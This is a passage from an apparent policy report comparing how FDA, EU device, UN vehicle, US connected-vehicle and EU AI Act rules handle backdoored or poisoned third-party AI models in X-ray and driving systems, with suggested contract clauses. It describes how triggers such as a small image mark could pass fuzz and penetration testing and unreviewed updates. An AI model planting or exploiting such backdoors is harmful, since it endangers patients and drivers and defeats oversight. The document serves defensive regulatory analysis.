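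How the rules apply also depends heavily on what the seller claims. Microsoft states that CxrReportGen Premium is not a medical device. A company that built the model into a product for diagnosing disease would probably become the device's manufacturer, and would be responsible to the FDA for a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

### What the FDA asks about another company's model

Binding American rules mostly concern the processes that medical-device makers follow. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the device's software components. A quality-system regulation that took effect in February 2026 also requires makers to ensure that suppliers meet their specifications.

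FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends ways to satisfy these rules but is not binding. It advises makers to assess every software component for security risks, including those from other companies, and to consider threats from the supply chain and from updates. For example, it suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter the data on it. This assumption is useful for backdoors because someone who can alter a medical image in transit can add a trigger to it. The guidance also advises makers to judge a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, since past incidents are a poor guide to the chance of an attack.

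An SBOM shows little about how a model was trained. It may name the software library that runs an X-ray model, but it is not designed to list the hospitals that supplied the films or the contractors who labelled them. The FDA does not require source code in an application, and accepts that a supplier's terms may deny the device maker access to it. In that case, the maker should plan how to update or replace the component if the supplier stops supporting it.

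The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, calls for much more information about training. The device maker should name the clinical sites that provided data, describe the people who labelled it and explain how it checked their work. If it started from a pretrained model, it should identify the training dataset and explain how it obtained the model. The description should be detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. A maker that bought a closed model could supply little of this without the developer's help.

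The draft lists data poisoning as a risk and mentions that attackers could embed backdoors during training. At a minimum, it recommends fuzz testing, which sends malformed inputs to the software, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither is likely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is a small mark in one corner of an X-ray, the file is still well-formed, and an attacker can use the mark without breaking into the model's server.

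Some of the draft's other suggestions would be more useful. Cryptographic fingerprints of the training data would reveal later tampering, but not films altered before the first fingerprint. The draft also suggests embedding hidden watermarks to prove who owns a model. Such a watermark can itself act as a backdoor, so a maker that used one would need to show that the watermark could not affect a patient's result.

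The FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation". The agency's guidance agenda places the final version on its lower-priority list, and MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that officials still planned to publish it. The draft may already influence reviews. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a dramatic increase in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. This is the firm's impression from its own cases. Abtahi and colleagues found that regulators rarely require tests of how medical models withstand deliberate attacks.

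### A possible file for foundation models

The FDA has acknowledged the problem of models that the device maker does not control. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no requirements. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how the rules should apply when a device relies on another company's foundation model, a large general model that many products can share. The FDA also raises the possibility of monitoring that model after the device goes on sale.

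MedTech Dive notes that the device maker and the FDA may not know how such a model works. One proposed solution is a "foundation model device master file", which would let the model's supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the device maker. The FDA already accepts master files for other components. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

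A master file could therefore let FDA reviewers learn where a model's training data came from without the device maker or the hospital finding out. That would still be an improvement if the reviewers looked for signs of poisoning. The FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on master files, so a firm rule probably won't come soon.

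### Updates that the regulator has approved in advance

American device makers generally need a new FDA review before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker describe certain changes in its original application. The maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). For the highest-risk devices, the maker can do this only if the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

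Suppose a plan allows a maker to retrain its X-ray classifier every year on films from new hospitals, as long as the new version still flags at least 93% of diseased films in a fixed test. If an employee at one of the new hospitals poisoned its films, the retrained model could still pass the test and go into use without another FDA review. When the FDA reviews the plan, it could reduce this risk by asking the maker to check the origin and labels of all new films.

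These plans work best when the device maker controls the updates. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that another company may update a device's AI after the device is on the market. If the supplier doesn't announce the update, the maker can't check whether it fits the plan. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks makers to explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they released, which they can do only if they know about it.

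### European medical-device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to set out measures against unauthorised access. Most diagnostic software needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and may visit its suppliers. It could therefore question the developer of an X-ray model even if the device maker can only send the model images and receive results.

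The 2017 regulation does not mention poisoned training data. A notified body could treat poisoning as part of the state of the art in security, but it decides for itself how closely to examine a supplier's training data. A maker needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect a device's safety or performance, and the regulation has no equivalent of the American change plan.

European hospitals can also make devices for their own use under lighter rules, as long as they do not supply them to other organisations and no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. If a hospital built its own X-ray tool on a hosted model, a notified body might therefore not examine it.

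### UN rules for vehicles

The United Nations sets the main international rules for vehicle cybersecurity. They bind vehicle makers seeking approval in countries that apply them, including Japan and EU members. The United States does not apply them, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

UN Regulation 155 requires a vehicle maker to have a certified cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks to each type of vehicle. The maker must also manage risks from suppliers, test whether its security measures work, and monitor vehicles on the road for attacks. An annex lists threats the maker must consider, including tampering with software before an update and hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored sign-recognition component fits the second description.

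The list as adopted in 2020 does not name poisoned training data. A thorough maker might trace a lane detector's labels back to the contractor who drew them, while another might accept the supplier's security certificate. Both could argue that they had managed the risk, and the approval authority would have to decide whether each had done enough.

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires vehicle manufacturers to record each version of the software that affects a vehicle's approval, along with data for checking its integrity. Before every update, the manufacturer must assess whether the change affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended. The approved software has an identification number that an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port.

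These records help show which model is in a car, but not whether that model already had a backdoor when the vehicle was approved. The regulation also applies only to software in the vehicle, so it does not cover a cloud model that labels footage used to train the next lane detector. The duty to manage suppliers under Regulation 155 might cover that model.

UN experts have also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems. It would require the maker to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and to report on how its vehicles perform in use. The timetable called for a vote in June 2026. New UN regulations usually take about half a year to enter into force, so this one would not be binding before 2027 even if the vote took place on time. An assessor could use the safety case to ask why the maker trusts a model it bought, but only if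 they think of backdoors.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, gives more detailed advice on AI safety in road vehicles, including how to choose and check training data. It deals mainly with errors and inadequate performance, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks. Both are relevant to backdoors, because a backdoor is an attack whose traces may be in the training data. Vehicle makers can contractually require their suppliers to follow either document.

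### Excluding suppliers by origin

The US Commerce Department's 2025 rule on connected vehicles bars the sale of passenger vehicles that contain certain software for connectivity or automated driving systems from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Carmakers have to declare that they comply, so they must find out who owns or controls their suppliers.

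The rule does not require any test of the software. It bans a driving model from a Chinese supplier even if the model is clean, and it allows a backdoored model from an American supplier. An employee at a permitted supplier could still be bribed to insert a backdoor, or the supplier could train its model on poisoned public data.

There is still a reasonable argument for the rule. A government may be able to order a company under its control to plant a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test by queries can rule out every kind of backdoor. If testing can't rule them out, excluding suppliers that a hostile government could command is one of the few measures left, though carmakers lose honest suppliers too. The rule's part on automated driving also covers only systems that can perform the whole driving task for sustained periods, not ordinary lane-keeping assistance.

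### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most explicit duty on poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components). The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name, even if another company hosts the model. In medicine, the provider is usually the device maker.

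The words "where appropriate" leave it unclear how much checking is enough. Article 15 also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". That description clearly covers a labelling contractor who alters X-rays, but it does not easily cover a company that plants a backdoor in its own product. Other parts of the Act, such as its duties on risk management and accuracy, would be a better basis for action against that company.

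The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, including most diagnostic software.

The Act lists type-approved vehicles separately and leaves nearly all their high-risk requirements to vehicle law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but carmakers do not have to comply with Article 15 directly. A lane detector will face a similar duty only if vehicle law creates one. The postponement therefore matters mainly to medicine, where an X-ray classifier will come under Article 15 in August 2028.

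This difference may not last, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same list as vehicles to reduce overlap between the AI Act and device law. If lawmakers adopted that change without adding a similar article to the device rules, medical devices would no longer be subject to their most specific requirement on poisoning.

When a product contains a language model, the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models also matter. These developers must publish a summary of their training content and, with some exceptions for open models, give technical information to companies that build on their models. Zhou and colleagues note that Article 55 adds adversarial testing and cybersecurity duties, but only for models classified as a systemic risk under the Act. A small language model in an X-ray product would be unlikely to qualify.

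### The rules compared on four questions

The table shows what each regime requires or recommends about a model from another company. The FDA row includes draft guidance, and the AI Act row covers the postponed duties for high-risk systems.

| Regime | Must the supplier disclose where its training data came from? | Must anyone test for backdoors? | Must someone re-examine updates? | Can the customer verify the served model? |
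|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The draft asks the device maker to tell the FDA | No | Yes, for significant changes outside an agreed plan | No |
| EU medical-device rules | Not specifically, though a notified body can ask | Not specifically | Yes, if the change could affect safety or performance | No |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | No, but the vehicle maker must manage supplier risks | Not specifically | Yes, the maker assesses every update | Partly, through version and integrity records |
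| US connected-vehicle rule | No, only who controls the supplier | No | Only for compliance with the ban | No |
| EU AI Act | The device maker must document it for the authorities | Not by name, but it must address poisoning where appropriate | Yes, after a substantial change that was not planned in advance | No |

When rules require information about training data, it goes to a regulator. A hospital that buys the finished device has no general right to see it. This protects trade secrets, and a regulator with specialist staff may make better use of the records than a hospital would. But the regulator relies on the device maker's account, which is itself based on what the supplier told the maker.

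Re-examining updates is the strongest part of most regulatory regimes, but it usually means testing performance again, and a backdoor may not affect performance. Re-examination would be more effective if it also covered changes to the training data, the labels and who has access to them.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of AI standards and laws, including the AI Act, NIST's guidance and Chinese rules for generative AI. They found that none requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. They did not include the medical or vehicle rules. UN Regulation 156 goes somewhat further than the others, mainly because the software is in the car and the maker can keep a record of it.

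### What contracts can add

A contract can give the customer rights that these rules leave out, if the supplier agrees. The *National Law Review* article on the FDA's discussion paper advises device makers to review their agreements with suppliers of foundation models, including what the supplier must disclose and whether the device maker can monitor the model. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the supplier and the company selling the high-risk system will often need a written agreement specifying the information and technical access that the seller needs to comply.

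For a hospital or vehicle maker worried about backdoors, the most useful clauses would cover:

| Subject | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Training | A list of data sources, base models, adapters and labelling contractors, and a duty to keep the records |
| Audit rights | A score for every class during tests, enough queries for a search, and access to the weights for an independent auditor at the supplier's site |
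| Changes | Advance notice of changes to the model or the serving software, time to retest, and the option of keeping the old version meanwhile |
| Identity | The fingerprint of the audited model, and signed evidence that the service is running it |
| Incidents | Prompt notice of a breach or suspected poisoning, and access to weights and logs for investigators |
| End of support | A copy of the model and its software with an independent third party |

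The clause on changes needs careful wording, because one that covers only "new models" would miss a new adapter or a rule in the serving software. The supplier will reasonably want to install urgent security patches at once, so the contract could allow those with immediate notice instead of advance notice. The last clause resembles the source-code escrow that the FDA suggests for other software. For a machine learning model, the deposit has to include the weights, because the code alone will not reproduce the model.

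Liability clauses determine who pays if the model causes harm. Cloud contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. For a hospital that pays Microsoft about $2,180 a year for a million X-rays, that limit would cover almost none of the cost of one missed cancer. The hospital could ask for a higher limit for deliberate tampering and unannounced changes. It could also ask the supplier to guarantee that the model contains no backdoor, but it would have to prove a breach, which is hard without the weights and training records. The incident clause may therefore be more useful than the guarantee.

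A single hospital that spends so little has hardly any bargaining power, but hospitals could negotiate as a group. A vehicle maker that orders a component for a million cars is in a much stronger position. If a supplier still refuses access to its weights, the customer has to decide whether the product is worth the risk.

In the EU, a contract cannot remove a patient's right to claim compensation from the companies responsible. A new product-liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the device. If the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective. A patient's lawyer might therefore obtain training records that the hospital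 requested but never received.
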